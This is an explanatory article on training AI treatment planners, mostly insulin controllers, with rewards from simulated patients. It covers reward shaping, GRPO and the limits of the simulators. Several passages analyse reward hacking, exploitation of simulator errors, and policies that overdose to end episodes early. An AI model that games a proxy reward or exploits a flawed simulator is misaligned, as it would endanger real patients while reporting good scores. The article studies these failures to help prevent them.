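# Using clinical simulators as reward signals for AI treatment planning

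## How a simulated patient can supply a reward

A clinical simulator is a program that takes a patient's state and a treatment and computes what happens next. Researchers use simulators to try out treatments that nobody has yet received and to train AI systems that recommend treatment. During training, the system proposes a treatment, such as an insulin dose, a rate of intravenous fluid or a radiotherapy plan. The simulator computes the result, and a scoring rule turns the result into a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the system so that its proposals receive higher rewards. This trial-and-error method is called reinforcement learning.

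Trial and error on real patients would be slow and would injure some of them. A simulated patient can go through the same night a thousand times, with a different dose each time. But the system learns the effects of treatment only from the simulator, and it learns which effects are desirable only from the score.

### One patient and two doses

Suppose an adviser chooses insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes too little insulin to control blood sugar. The patient's blood glucose is 280 mg/dL, and the usual target range is 70 to 180. The adviser gives one dose now and may give another in two hours, and the episode ends two hours after that. The patient eats nothing. In this invented patient, each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL in the first two hours after the injection and by another 25 in the next two.

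The *state* is everything about the patient that affects what happens next. Here it is the glucose level together with the insulin still to act, because a reading of 160 with four units still to act is heading for 60, while the same reading with none will stay where it is. An *action* is a dose. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what the adviser knows of the patient to a dose, and it may be a short formula, a neural network or a language model. The *transition* is the step from one state and action to the next state. The simulator computes this step, which usually involves some chance. In *Medical world models*, a review of the field, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) write it as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each possible next state given the present state and the action.

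The *reward* is the number that training is designed to maximize. In this example, it is 10 points if glucose finishes inside the target band, −10 if it finishes below 70, and 0 if it finishes too high. Rewards over an episode add up to a *return*, in which a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ^*k*. The *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A steady plan of 2 units and then 1 brings glucose to 220 and then 140, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A fast plan of 4 units and then none brings glucose to 160 and then 60, for a return of −9.

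Patients vary, and policies often choose partly at random, so training works on the average. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the standard definition of expected return, which written out is

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy may produce. An adviser that chose the steady plan three times in four and the fast plan otherwise would have J = 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × (−9) = 4.5. Training looks for a policy with a larger J.

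In practice, an adviser could not observe the insulin in a patient's blood or the sugar on its way from the gut. Its glucose readings would also be delayed and imperfect. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (2026) gives the controller the past hour of sensor readings, insulin deliveries and announced meals instead of a single reading. In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulator with faulty and delayed sensors, and they compute the score from the true glucose, which the model never receives. Access to the true value is an advantage of simulators, because in a clinic the person scoring the advice often has no better measurement than the adviser had.

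### What goes into a simulator

Simulators differ most in what their makers build them from, and this largely settles how they can go wrong.

Mechanistic simulators of physiology, such as the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes that Sarkar uses, consist of equations for processes in the body. Li and colleagues start from published equations for glucose, insulin and physical activity, and set them up for eight types of patient who differ in body mass and in how much their glucose rises at dawn. They also model the equipment. A blocked pump delivers less insulin than the adviser ordered, and an adviser trained only with pumps that never fail gets no practice in detecting the shortfall.

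In radiotherapy, the equations come from physics. Jafar and Jia (2025) explain in *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* that a treatment planning system, the software hospitals use to prepare radiation treatment, models how a machine produces radiation and how the radiation interacts with an individual patient's anatomy. The system produces a map of the dose in each organ, but the map does not show whether the tumour will shrink or the bowel will be harmed.

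Researchers fit a learned patient model to past records when nobody has adequate equations. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this for sepsis, a dangerous organ failure that follows infection, in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*. They divided 20,092 intensive-care stays into four-hour steps and trained a neural network to predict 42 clinical variables one step ahead for any of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Liu and colleagues point out, however, that hospital records mix the course of a disease with clinicians' treatment habits. If doctors give the most drugs to the sickest patients, a model fitted to the records may associate the drugs with death. Some simulators are hybrids that use equations for part of the body and a fitted network for the rest.

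A language model can also play the patient. *Doctor-R1* (2025) instructs the model to stay in character and disclose its deeper concerns only gradually. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google generated 57,000 cases of this sort in *ResidencyRL* (2026). One of their patients, a woman with swollen lips, will say only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless the doctor asks for its name. In such a simulator, the adviser's knowledge changes from turn to turn much more than the patient's body does. This can train a system to ask the right question, but the simulator has no equation for how far four units of insulin will lower a patient's glucose, so the system can't learn that from it.

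### Four uses of a simulated result

A simulation's result can reach an adviser as a final score, a reward at each step, worked examples from a teacher, or a forecast that the adviser consults before deciding. The first three train the adviser by changing its weights, the numbers inside the network, while a forecast leaves them unchanged.

A *final score* is a single grade for the whole episode. Liévin and colleagues let the consultation run for up to 60 messages and then grade it for diagnosis, management, communication and other qualities, with penalties for unsafe conduct. For glucose, Li and colleagues combine three measures into a score from 0 to 100. Half the weight goes to time in range, the share of time that glucose stays within a target band (here a tight one of about 72 to 144 mg/dL). Another 35% goes to avoiding readings below 70 mg/dL, and 15% to keeping glucose steady. They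 use the score for testing, but it could serve equally well as a reward. Its weights are judgements about harm. Each percentage point of time below 70 lowers the score by 2.3 points, up to a limit, and it takes nearly five percentage points of time in range to make up for that.

*Step-by-step rewards* arrive after every action. Sarkar's reward depends on the next glucose value. It is −15,000 at or below 39 mg/dL, and otherwise ten times the difference between 100 and a standard index of glucose risk. A reading of about 112 earns the full 1,000 points, a reading of 260 earns about 750, and a reading of 40, just above the cutoff, still earns about 640. The penalty cancels fifteen steps of perfect control, so the designer clearly meant the policy to stay well above the cutoff. The formula penalizes milder lows much less. A reading of 60 earns about 860, more than a reading of 260 does.

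*Training examples from a teacher* pass the reward to a language model indirectly. Sarkar first trained a conventional neural network on simulated patients with step rewards, then had this teacher dose more simulated patients and recorded what it did. A fixed program turned each situation into text, and two language models of 8 billion parameters learned to reproduce the teacher's dose. The student models never receive a reward, but the teacher's reward shaped every example they copy, including the mistakes. Copying also lets errors grow, because a small error in one dose leads to a glucose level that the teacher seldom reached, where the student has few examples to follow and its next error is likely to be larger.

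With *forecasts at decision time*, the adviser proposes a few doses, the simulator computes the effect of each, and the adviser picks one. Wu and colleagues tried this with three general-purpose language models, without further training, and got mixed results. They judged the choices by off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past care to estimate how well a different policy would have done. On one estimate, GPT-4.1-mini rose from 6.1 to 7.6 and o3 from 8.3 to 8.8, while Gemini-3-Flash fell from 8.2 to 4.1. On another, all three improved. A model that has never practised with a simulator can misread its forecasts, for instance by choosing whichever dose improves the next few hours.

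A model can also adapt to a patient without training or forecasts. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a language model acts in the simulator with its weights fixed. It keeps written notes on how that patient has responded to meals and insulin, and rereads them the next day.

### Bonuses along the way

A reward that comes only at the end of treatment is hard to learn from, because a single score after a hundred doses gives little indication of which doses mattered. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, has repeatedly led to unintended behaviour. In a 1998 experiment described in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a bonus for progress towards a goal. The cyclist rode in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

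The insulin adviser can fail in the same way. Suppose a designer wants to encourage early progress and adds a 20-point bonus if glucose is in the band at the halfway reading. The fast plan has brought glucose down to 160 by then and gets the bonus, while the steady plan is still at 220 and does not. The fast plan's return rises from −9 to 11, above the steady plan's 9, so training now favours the plan that ends in hypoglycaemia.

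Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot do this. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ be 20 for a reading in the band, zero for any other reading, and zero once the episode is over. On its first step, the fast plan earns 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18. On its second step, it leaves that state and earns 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20, which the discount reduces to −18, cancelling the first step's gain. The steady plan never reaches a state with a potential above zero before the episode ends, so it gains and loses nothing.

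| Plan | Glucose at start, halfway, end (mg/dL) | Return from the outcome alone | With a 20-point halfway bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 2 units, then 1 | 280, 220, 140 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Fast: 4 units, then none | 280, 160, 60 | −9 | 11 | −9 |

The cancellation is general. Each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the discounting makes the two amounts equal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out the result for an episode of T steps, where the shaped return equals the original return plus γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The policy does not choose the first state, so if the potential at the end is zero, every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. With a starting potential of 5, both plans would have lost 5 points.

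The condition at the end matters because without it, the finished episode would have kept its 20 points for being in the band, and the steady plan would have gained a further 16.2 points while the fast plan gained nothing. This mistake would help the right plan here, but with a different potential it could help the wrong one.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the transitions or the rewards, no other form of added bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, as Bahrpeyma notes. Other bonuses may still work in a particular case. The step rewards that Wu and colleagues use for sepsis do not have the guaranteed form because one term applies whenever a patient's organ-failure score stays unchanged above zero, and no potential reproduces that term along with the others. Their reward may still be a good one, but the theorem does not cover it. The theorem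 also does not guarantee faster learning, and it preserves the designer's original objective even if that objective is poor.

### From scores to a changed language model

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and its weights determine how probable each token is. Fine-tuning the model on a reward changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues use it with simulated patients, as do Liévin and colleagues.

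The model answers the same prompt several times, and a scoring rule grades each answer. GRPO calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one. The training objective also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

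Suppose the insulin adviser is a language model that answers four times for the patient at 280. Three answers give the steady plan and score 9, and one gives the fast plan and scores −9. The average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is about 7.8, so each steady answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the fast one has an advantage of −1.73. After the update, the model is somewhat more likely to propose the steady plan of 2 units and then 1. If all four answers had been the same, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them.

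Earlier methods, including the one behind Sarkar's teacher, train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and compare each result with that estimate. GRPO needs no second network because it compares each result with the group's average instead. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, notes that GRPO often uses far more answers per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per prompt.

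Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it may scale away most of an enormous penalty that a designer sets for a medical catastrophe and expects to dominate training. If the −9 in the example were −15,000, the four advantages would not change, and the bad answer would still get −1.73.

When treatment runs over many steps, the "answer" is a whole episode. If only the final outcome is scored, every token in the episode receives the same advantage, so a well-judged question becomes less probable when the consultation ends badly. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with step-by-step rewards, where a token's advantage is the sum of the standardized rewards for the steps that end after it. This version assigns credit more finely, but the designer has more rewards to get right.

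### A wrong score or a wrong simulator

Nothing in this setup checks whether a high return is good for a patient. It might not be, for two separate reasons that the insulin example can illustrate.

The simulator correctly computed a final glucose of 60 for the fast plan, but the score, with its 20-point halfway bonus, still rewarded the plan. The halfway reading was a proxy reward, a stand-in for the outcome that matters. A policy that raises its proxy reward while the true outcome gets worse is reward hacking.

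Suppose the bonus is removed, which makes the score sound again, but the simulator wrongly omits insulin's effect after two hours. In the simulator, the fast plan then lowers glucose from 280 to 160 and keeps it there, inside the band, for a return of 9. The steady plan lowers it to 220 and then 190, just above the band, for a return of zero. Training again selects the fast plan, and a real patient would again end at 60. This is model exploitation, in which training selects a policy because the simulator is wrong about its effects. Potential-based shaping does not prevent this, because it preserves whichever policy is best in the simulator.

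The two errors require different checks. In the first case, a clinician who read the simulated glucose record would see the 60 and object to the score. In the second, the record shows a patient resting comfortably at 160, and nothing in the simulation reveals the error. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as measurements from real patients or a second simulator that does not share the mistake.

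## Insulin dosing on virtual patients with type 1 diabetes

An artificial pancreas consists of a sensor that reads glucose under the skin every few minutes, a pump that delivers insulin, and a control algorithm that sets the dose. With many systems, the wearer also reports the carbohydrate in each meal, which is tedious and easy to get wrong. Researchers use reinforcement learning partly to remove this step. They do much of the training on a mechanistic simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, which is the most widely used of its kind according to *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*.

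### From a meal to a sensor reading

The UVA/Padova simulator represents the body as compartments, pools of sugar or insulin that drain into one another at rates that differ between patients. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) gives the full equations.

Food starts in the stomach as a solid, becomes liquid in a second compartment and moves to the gut, which passes glucose into the blood. Insulin from the pump first collects under the skin. Some enters the blood directly, and the rest enters after its molecules separate from one another. The insulin then moves between the blood and the liver while the body breaks it down.

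The core of the model tracks two pools of glucose. Gₚ is the glucose in the blood and in tissues that exchange with it quickly, and Gₜ is the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle and fat. In simplified notation,

dGₚ/dt = P + R − B − E − k₁Gₚ + k₂Gₜ

dGₜ/dt = −M + k₁Gₚ − k₂Gₜ

P is the glucose the liver makes, and R is the glucose arriving from the gut. B is the constant amount the brain and red blood cells use. E is the loss in urine, which is zero until glucose passes a threshold. M is the amount the slower tissues use, which depends on insulin. The terms with k₁ and k₂ move glucose between the two pools.

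Insulin lowers P and raises M, but neither effect is immediate. M depends on a quantity X, the action of insulin in the tissues, which trails behind the insulin level I in the blood:

dX/dt = p × [(I − I_b) − X]

Here I_b is the patient's baseline insulin level and p sets how fast X changes. With an invented p of 0.02 per minute, X would cover 45% of the distance to a new level in half an hour and 70% in an hour. It would fade just as slowly after the insulin had left the blood.

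The controller receives a sensor reading instead of Gₚ. The reading contains errors, and it lags behind blood glucose because glucose takes time to reach the fluid under the skin. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) models three commercial sensors and two pumps. The simulated sensor errors persist from one reading to the next, as real ones do, which makes them harder for a controller to average out than independent errors. Their distribution did not differ significantly from that of errors from 56 real sensors worn by 28 people.

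### How the virtual patients were made

Each virtual patient is a set of values for the model's parameters, 26 of which can vary in the 2008 version. The developers wanted realistic combinations of values, since a person's insulin sensitivity, weight and liver function are related. At the time, they had reliable data on such combinations only for adults without diabetes. They fitted the model to 204 healthy people, according to a doctoral thesis by Visentin. To create virtual adults with type 1 diabetes, they kept the spread and correlations found in healthy adults and changed some of the averages, for instance by raising the liver's resting glucose production. They then raised insulin sensitivity for children and lowered it for adolescents, and drew 100 patients at random for each age group.

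Randomly drawn parameters can produce virtual patients who could not exist, so for the 2013 version Dalla Man and colleagues rejected any patient whose parameters were too far from the average, or whose glucose would settle at 300 mg/dL or less without insulin. They also gave each patient a duration of diabetes, because the body's glucagon response to low glucose weakens over the years. Glucagon is a hormone that makes the liver release sugar.

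Machine-learning researchers mostly use simglucose, a free Python version of the simulator that Jinyu Xie released in 2018 with ten virtual adults, ten adolescents and ten children. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* uses simglucose because the proprietary simulator requires algorithms to run inside MATLAB's Simulink software. Simglucose implements the 2008 model, so it lacks the glucagon response and other features that the proprietary simulator's developers added later.

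### What the FDA accepted

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of artificial-pancreas controllers. In April, it permitted a clinical trial of a controller based only on simulated tests. The University of Virginia later announced that researchers had tried the new system on 20 patients: 11 in Virginia, six in Padova and three in Montpellier.

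The argument for replacing animal trials with simulation was that tests on a few animals show little about how a controller copes with different people, and that nobody can run the worst accidents on patients. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jams and empties its 300 units at full speed. Blood glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient with very high insulin sensitivity, but took more than two hours to fall that far in one with very low sensitivity.

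Later papers often call the simulator "FDA-approved", but Kovatchev and colleagues themselves wrote that it was premature to claim an approval label, and that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people. Dalla Man and colleagues note that the FDA accepted both the 2008 and 2013 versions for a single meal only. They warn that the simulator can run several meals but the results would not be realistic, because the patient's parameters never change. Reinforcement learning studies nevertheless routinely simulate weeks or years of meals. They also use the simulator to train controllers, although the FDA accepted it for screening them. Training adds the risk that a controller learns to exploit the simulator's errors.

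### Simulated and real glucose

Kovatchev and colleagues checked that their virtual patients reproduced three kinds of clinical data: how far a unit of insulin lowers glucose in different people, the glucose records of children in a sensor trial, and moderate drops in glucose that researchers at Virginia had induced in adults. In later closed-loop trials, however, real patients had hypoglycaemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL) far more often than the virtual ones, as Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*.

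Erring in this direction is dangerous because a policy trained on patients who seldom go low is penalized too little for aggressive dosing. The 2013 version addressed this by making insulin act more strongly as glucose falls, and it also modelled glucagon. Dalla Man and colleagues tested the change on data from a study that lowered 32 patients' glucose to 50 mg/dL at 1 mg/dL per minute. The study had not used tracers to separate the liver's glucose production from the tissues' consumption, so they could test the new term only within a simpler model. Visentin and colleagues reported that the updated simulator matched the glucose records of a clinical trial. However, simglucose users still train on the 2008 equations.

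### A score for each reading

Many rewards for insulin dosing, including Sarkar's, are built on a risk index that Boris Kovatchev helped to develop. For a reading g in mg/dL,

risk(g) = 10 × f(g)², where f(g) = 1.509 × [(ln g)^1.084 − 5.381]

The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end. Squaring makes departures in either direction count as risk and gives large ones disproportionate weight.

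| Glucose (mg/dL) | (ln g)^1.084 | f(g) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.387 | −1.500 | 22.5 |
| 70 | 4.797 | −0.881 | 7.8 |
| 112.5 | 5.381 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 180 | 5.964 | 0.879 | 7.7 |
| 250 | 6.374 | 1.498 | 22.4 |

The two edges of the target range, 70 and 180, have almost the same risk, although 70 is much closer to 112.5, where the risk is zero. A reading of 50 is about as bad as one of 250. The reward is the negative of the risk, sometimes rescaled.

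The asymmetry reflects how quickly the two conditions cause harm. High glucose damages blood vessels, eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, whereas severely low glucose can kill within six hours, as Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*. Low glucose is also harder to correct. More insulin lowers a high reading, but after an overdose an insulin-only controller can only stop the pump.

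Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, used a harsher version of the index that gives a reading of 70 the same risk as one of 280. They also tried rewarding time in range or closeness to a target value, and found that the risk index led to fewer lows. Huang and colleagues objected that a reward of the same shape as Sarkar's treated readings between 40 and 70 too mildly, and replaced that part with a smooth curve that falls steadily as readings approach 40.

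### Doses that are still acting

A controller may not receive a rising glucose reading until half an hour after the meal that caused it. In *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016) put the sensor delay at up to 30 minutes, the insulin absorption delay at up to 20 minutes, and the total delay at almost an hour. The insulin then keeps working long after the reading starts to fall.

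The simplest reinforcement learning methods treat the latest glucose reading as the whole state, so they keep dosing without accounting for insulin that is still active from earlier doses. Fox and colleagues instead give the policy the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses.

Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, replaced the history with a single running total of insulin still in effect. At each step, the program multiplies the old total by a constant λ and adds the latest dose:

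effective dose now = λ × previous effective dose + last dose given

With λ set to 0.99, a dose still counts for half its size 69 steps later. A policy with this one extra number earned about as much reward as a network that processed 15 steps of history, and it trained in about a third of the time.

They also changed simglucose to make learning manageable. They removed the sensor noise and allowed only whole doses from 0 to 5 units, instead of any amount up to 30. Episodes began between 150 and 195 mg/dL and ended if glucose fell below 70 or rose above 200, compared with an upper limit of 350 in the original. They trained on one virtual patient, adult 009. Their reward added 10 points for each reading between 100 and 150, subtracted 100 when an episode ended outside the limits, and subtracted a small penalty for insulin.

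The results depend heavily on those limits. All ten test episodes of Basu and colleagues' policy ended above 200, according to their list of final readings, though they describe the policy as conservative and note that it never ended a test episode in hypoglycaemia. The policy without the running total ended all ten below 70, and the one with a full history ended four low and six high. So the running total stopped the overdosing, but none of the three policies kept this patient within the limits, even with a perfect sensor.

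### Episodes that end early

Simulations usually stop when glucose reaches a level from which recovery is unlikely. If the reward at each step is the negative of a risk score that is never below zero, continuing can never raise the total reward. A policy can therefore score higher by ending the episode early, and the quickest way to do that is a massive insulin overdose.

An invented example shows when an overdose can have a higher return than careful treatment. Ten days contain 2,880 five-minute steps, so careful treatment at an average risk of 6 per step has an undiscounted return of about −17,000. An overdose with a penalty of 150 per step that ends the episode after two hours has a return of only −3,600.

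With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Fox and colleagues used, however, careful treatment scores better, at about −600 compared with about −3,200 for the overdose. But a policy early in training may not have learned to treat carefully. On their index, leaving a patient at 400 mg/dL incurs a penalty of 56 per step, for a discounted total of about −5,600, so the overdose still scores better than that.

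Fox and colleagues therefore subtracted 100,000 from the reward whenever glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. On six patients, the penalty cut the share of ten-day test runs with a catastrophic failure, defined as glucose below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% to 0.2%. When they adapted a trained policy to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and instead added 100 to every reward, so that keeping the patient alive normally earned a positive reward. The added constant matters because the policy can influence when an episode ends; if all episodes had the same length, it would change nothing.

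### Controllers and their results

Reinforcement learning controllers for insulin differ in how much of the dosing they decide and how much they rely on the patient. Daskalaki and colleagues' controller adjusted the background insulin rate and the mealtime dosing ratio once a day. Patients still reported their meals, with some error, and the cost function weighted low blood glucose ten times as heavily as high blood glucose. The virtual patients spent 95.66% of the time in the normal range, or 93.02% when insulin sensitivity also varied during the day.

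Fox and colleagues attempted the harder task of choosing a dose every five minutes with no meal reports. They trained a separate neural network for each of simglucose's 30 patients using soft actor-critic, which rewards the network for varied choices as well as good results. They scaled the maximum dose to each patient and mapped half of the network's output range to zero insulin. When they removed this mapping for one child, catastrophic failures rose from none to 6.6% of runs.

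They compared the networks with two conventional methods. A PID controller sets the dose from how far glucose is above its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Basal-bolus treatment imitates a careful patient by giving insulin at a steady background rate and adding a calculated dose at each meal. The table gives medians over ten-day test runs, except in the last column.

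| Method | Meals reported? | Risk | Time in range | Time below 70 | Runs with catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 8.86 | 71.68% | 1.98% | 0.12% |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 6.50 | 72.68% | 0.73% | 0.07% |
| Basal-bolus | Yes | 8.34 | 71.09% | 2.60% | 0.26% |
| PID with meal doses | Yes | 8.31 | 76.54% | 3.23% | 0.00% |
| Reinforcement learning with meal doses | Yes | 4.24 | 77.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

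Without meal reports, the learned policy's advantage is mainly in avoiding lows, and its time in range is only a percentage point better than PID's. The paper's headline result, a fall in median risk of nearly 50%, compares the last row with basal-bolus treatment, so it applies to a controller that needs meal reports. The abstract also reports a fall in total time in hypoglycaemia from 4,610 days to 6. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures, which show that a quarter of the last method's runs spent about 0.9% of their time or more below 70. Over 90,000 simulated days, those runs alone would account for about 200 days of hypoglycaemia.

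Fox and colleagues also compared their results with a study of real patients, who spent 52% of their time in range. The virtual patients spent 71% of their time in range on basal-bolus treatment, which they followed perfectly. Much of the gap between simulated and real results may therefore arise because the virtual patients are easier to treat, whichever controller is used.

Their account of the failures in testing is at least as useful as the averages. When they used the final version of each network, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they instead picked the version with the lowest risk on separate validation days, nearly a fifth of runs still failed. The rate fell to 0.07% when they first excluded every version that let glucose drop below 30 during validation. Rare failures were also easy to miss. Networks adapted from one patient to another failed in 20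 of 9,000 runs, but none of these failures occurred in the first five test seeds, which covered more than 12 years of simulated life. The patient with the highest failure rate was adult 009, whom Basu and colleagues later happened to pick.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the policy a smaller job. It starts from the formula in ordinary dose calculators:

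dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active

The network multiplies each of the three terms by a number between 0.2 and 2. For example, a patient might have a carbohydrate ratio of 10 grams per unit, a correction factor of 40, a glucose target of 120 and one unit of insulin still active. If the patient eats a 60-gram meal at a glucose of 200, the standard dose is 6 units for the meal, plus 2 for the correction, minus 1 for the active insulin, or 7 units. Multipliers of 1.1, 0.8 and 1 would raise the dose to 7.2 units. These limits let the policy change a dose substantially without departing completely from established practice.

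The reward is the average score of the readings in the five hours after a meal, or up to the next meal if that comes sooner. A reading in range scores 0.5, one from 180 to 300 scores −0.8, and one from 30 to 70 scores −1.5. In the paper's illustration, a dose that kept glucose in range 58.3% of the time scored slightly lower than one that kept it in range 53.3% of the time, because the first dose caused more lows. The bands are crude, so a reading of 69 gets the same penalty as one of 31.

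Zhu and colleagues trained a general policy on an average virtual patient and then adapted it to each individual over 180 simulated days. In a 90-day test, time in range rose from 74.1% with the standard calculator to 80.9% in ten adults, and from 54.9% to 61.6% in ten adolescents. Time below range fell in both groups, from 5.5% to 1.9% in the adults. Although the team had added carbohydrate-counting errors and daily swings in insulin sensitivity to the simulations, they cautioned that a simulator might still overstate the benefit.

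Recent work has concentrated on safety. In January 2026, Huang and colleagues published a controller that needs no meal reports and combines reinforcement learning with a learned forecast of the patient's glucose. It simulates several candidate dose sequences, discards any that it predicts will take glucose below 54 mg/dL, and chooses the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If none is left, a simple safety rule sets the dose. Virtual adults spent 72.51% of their time in range, which Huang and colleagues report as a 2.54% improvement on their baseline, with no increase in severe highs or lows. They also describe work on offline training, in which a policy learns from the records of a PID controller without experimenting on a patient. This approach raised time in range from 61.6% to 65.3% with less than a tenth of the usual training data.

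The tasks have become harder since 2016 as researchers took away the meal reports, so the worsening figures don't show that controllers have become worse. Zhu and colleagues also point out that differences in meals and in random variation prevent direct comparison between papers. To compare two methods meaningfully, researchers need to test them on the same virtual patients and meals.

### What the virtual patients leave out

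*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator, the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) let insulin sensitivity vary through the day and added the rise in glucose that many people have overnight. They consider the new version valid for a single day, but policies train on much longer periods.

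Exercise is a larger gap, because it can lower glucose quickly and the UVA/Padova simulator does not model it. Resalat and colleagues (2019), in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, built a separate set of virtual patients with an exercise model. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, they used data from 20 people with type 1 diabetes and checked the virtual patients by making a twin of each person and comparing how long the twin and the person spent in the target range.

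| Missing from the 2008 model | Where researchers have added it |
|---|---|
| Glucagon, and insulin's stronger effect at low glucose | 2013 version |
| Changes in insulin sensitivity during the day, and the overnight rise | 2018 version |
| Exercise | Resalat and colleagues' patients; *DiabAgent* |
| Errors in reported carbohydrate | Zhu and colleagues' customized version |
| Blocked pumps | *DiabAgent* |

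Illness and stress can raise glucose for days, but the 2013 equations have no term for either. Fox and colleagues add that the virtual patients do not differ by sex or ethnicity, so nobody can use them to test whether a policy works equally well across these groups.

The simulations that Fox and colleagues ran make policies look more dangerous than they would be in real life, because the virtual patient eats only at scheduled times. A person who feels shaky at 60 mg/dL will usually eat or drink something sugary, which would have prevented some of the failures they counted, at least while the patient was awake.

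## Language models that dose insulin in simulation

The insulin controllers described so far take in only numbers. A patient who plans to skip lunch, or who suspects that the pump is leaking, can report this only if the designers have provided an input for it. A language model can read such a message and give reasons for a dose in words. Researchers have tried language models as insulin controllers, using the simulator's feedback in different ways. LLM-RLEF (2024) uses the feedback to change the language model's weights. LLM-T1D (July 2026) uses it to train a conventional controller, and two language models learn to copy that controller's doses. DiabAgent (November 2026) keeps the weights fixed, and its language model keeps written notes on how each patient responds. All three systems have dosed only simulated people.

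### Fine-tuning on simulated glucose

In reinforcement learning with environment feedback (RLEF), the environment is whatever responds to the policy. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Liu, Luo and Zhu (2024) fine-tuned a language model on rewards for the doses it gave in simglucose. Wu and colleagues later used a similar method for sepsis, replacing simglucose with a learned patient model.

The tuned model dosed better than conventional reinforcement learning policies and language models without the tuning, and it made better use of its simulated experience. It also improved on three sets of medical exam questions, which is surprising because fine-tuning on a narrow task often makes a model worse at other things.

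Two of the same researchers, Luo and Zhu, then measured how well language models dose insulin without training in the simulator (*Are Large Language Models Dynamic Treatment Planners?*, 2025). They gave each model the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin rates as text, and every 15 minutes the model chose a rate between 0 and 9 units per hour. An episode lasted 16 hours, or until glucose fell below 40 or rose above 500 mg/dL. For comparison, they trained small neural networks on the same task with reinforcement learning. They rescaled every return to between 0 and 100%.

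The best small network scored 66.1% overall. Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, scored 62.8% with 7 billion parameters, and versions with 14 and 32 billion did no better. Every language model with more than a billion parameters beat the network on adults, but no language model beat it on adolescents or children, whose simulated glucose changes faster.

Language models are appealing here because a designer can give them medical advice in a sentence. Building the same advice into a small network takes engineering, and Luo and Zhu found that it can backfire. One of their networks learned by trying random doses, and they tried to make it more cautious by setting about 57% of those doses to zero. The version trained on adults improved from 27.7% to 44.9%, but the version trained on children fell from 66.1% to 36.3%, which they attributed to doses too small to control the children's glucose.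 The language models gave too much insulin when asked to reason step by step, and their reasoning contained arithmetic errors and misread times. These were small models from 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

### A student that copies a trained controller

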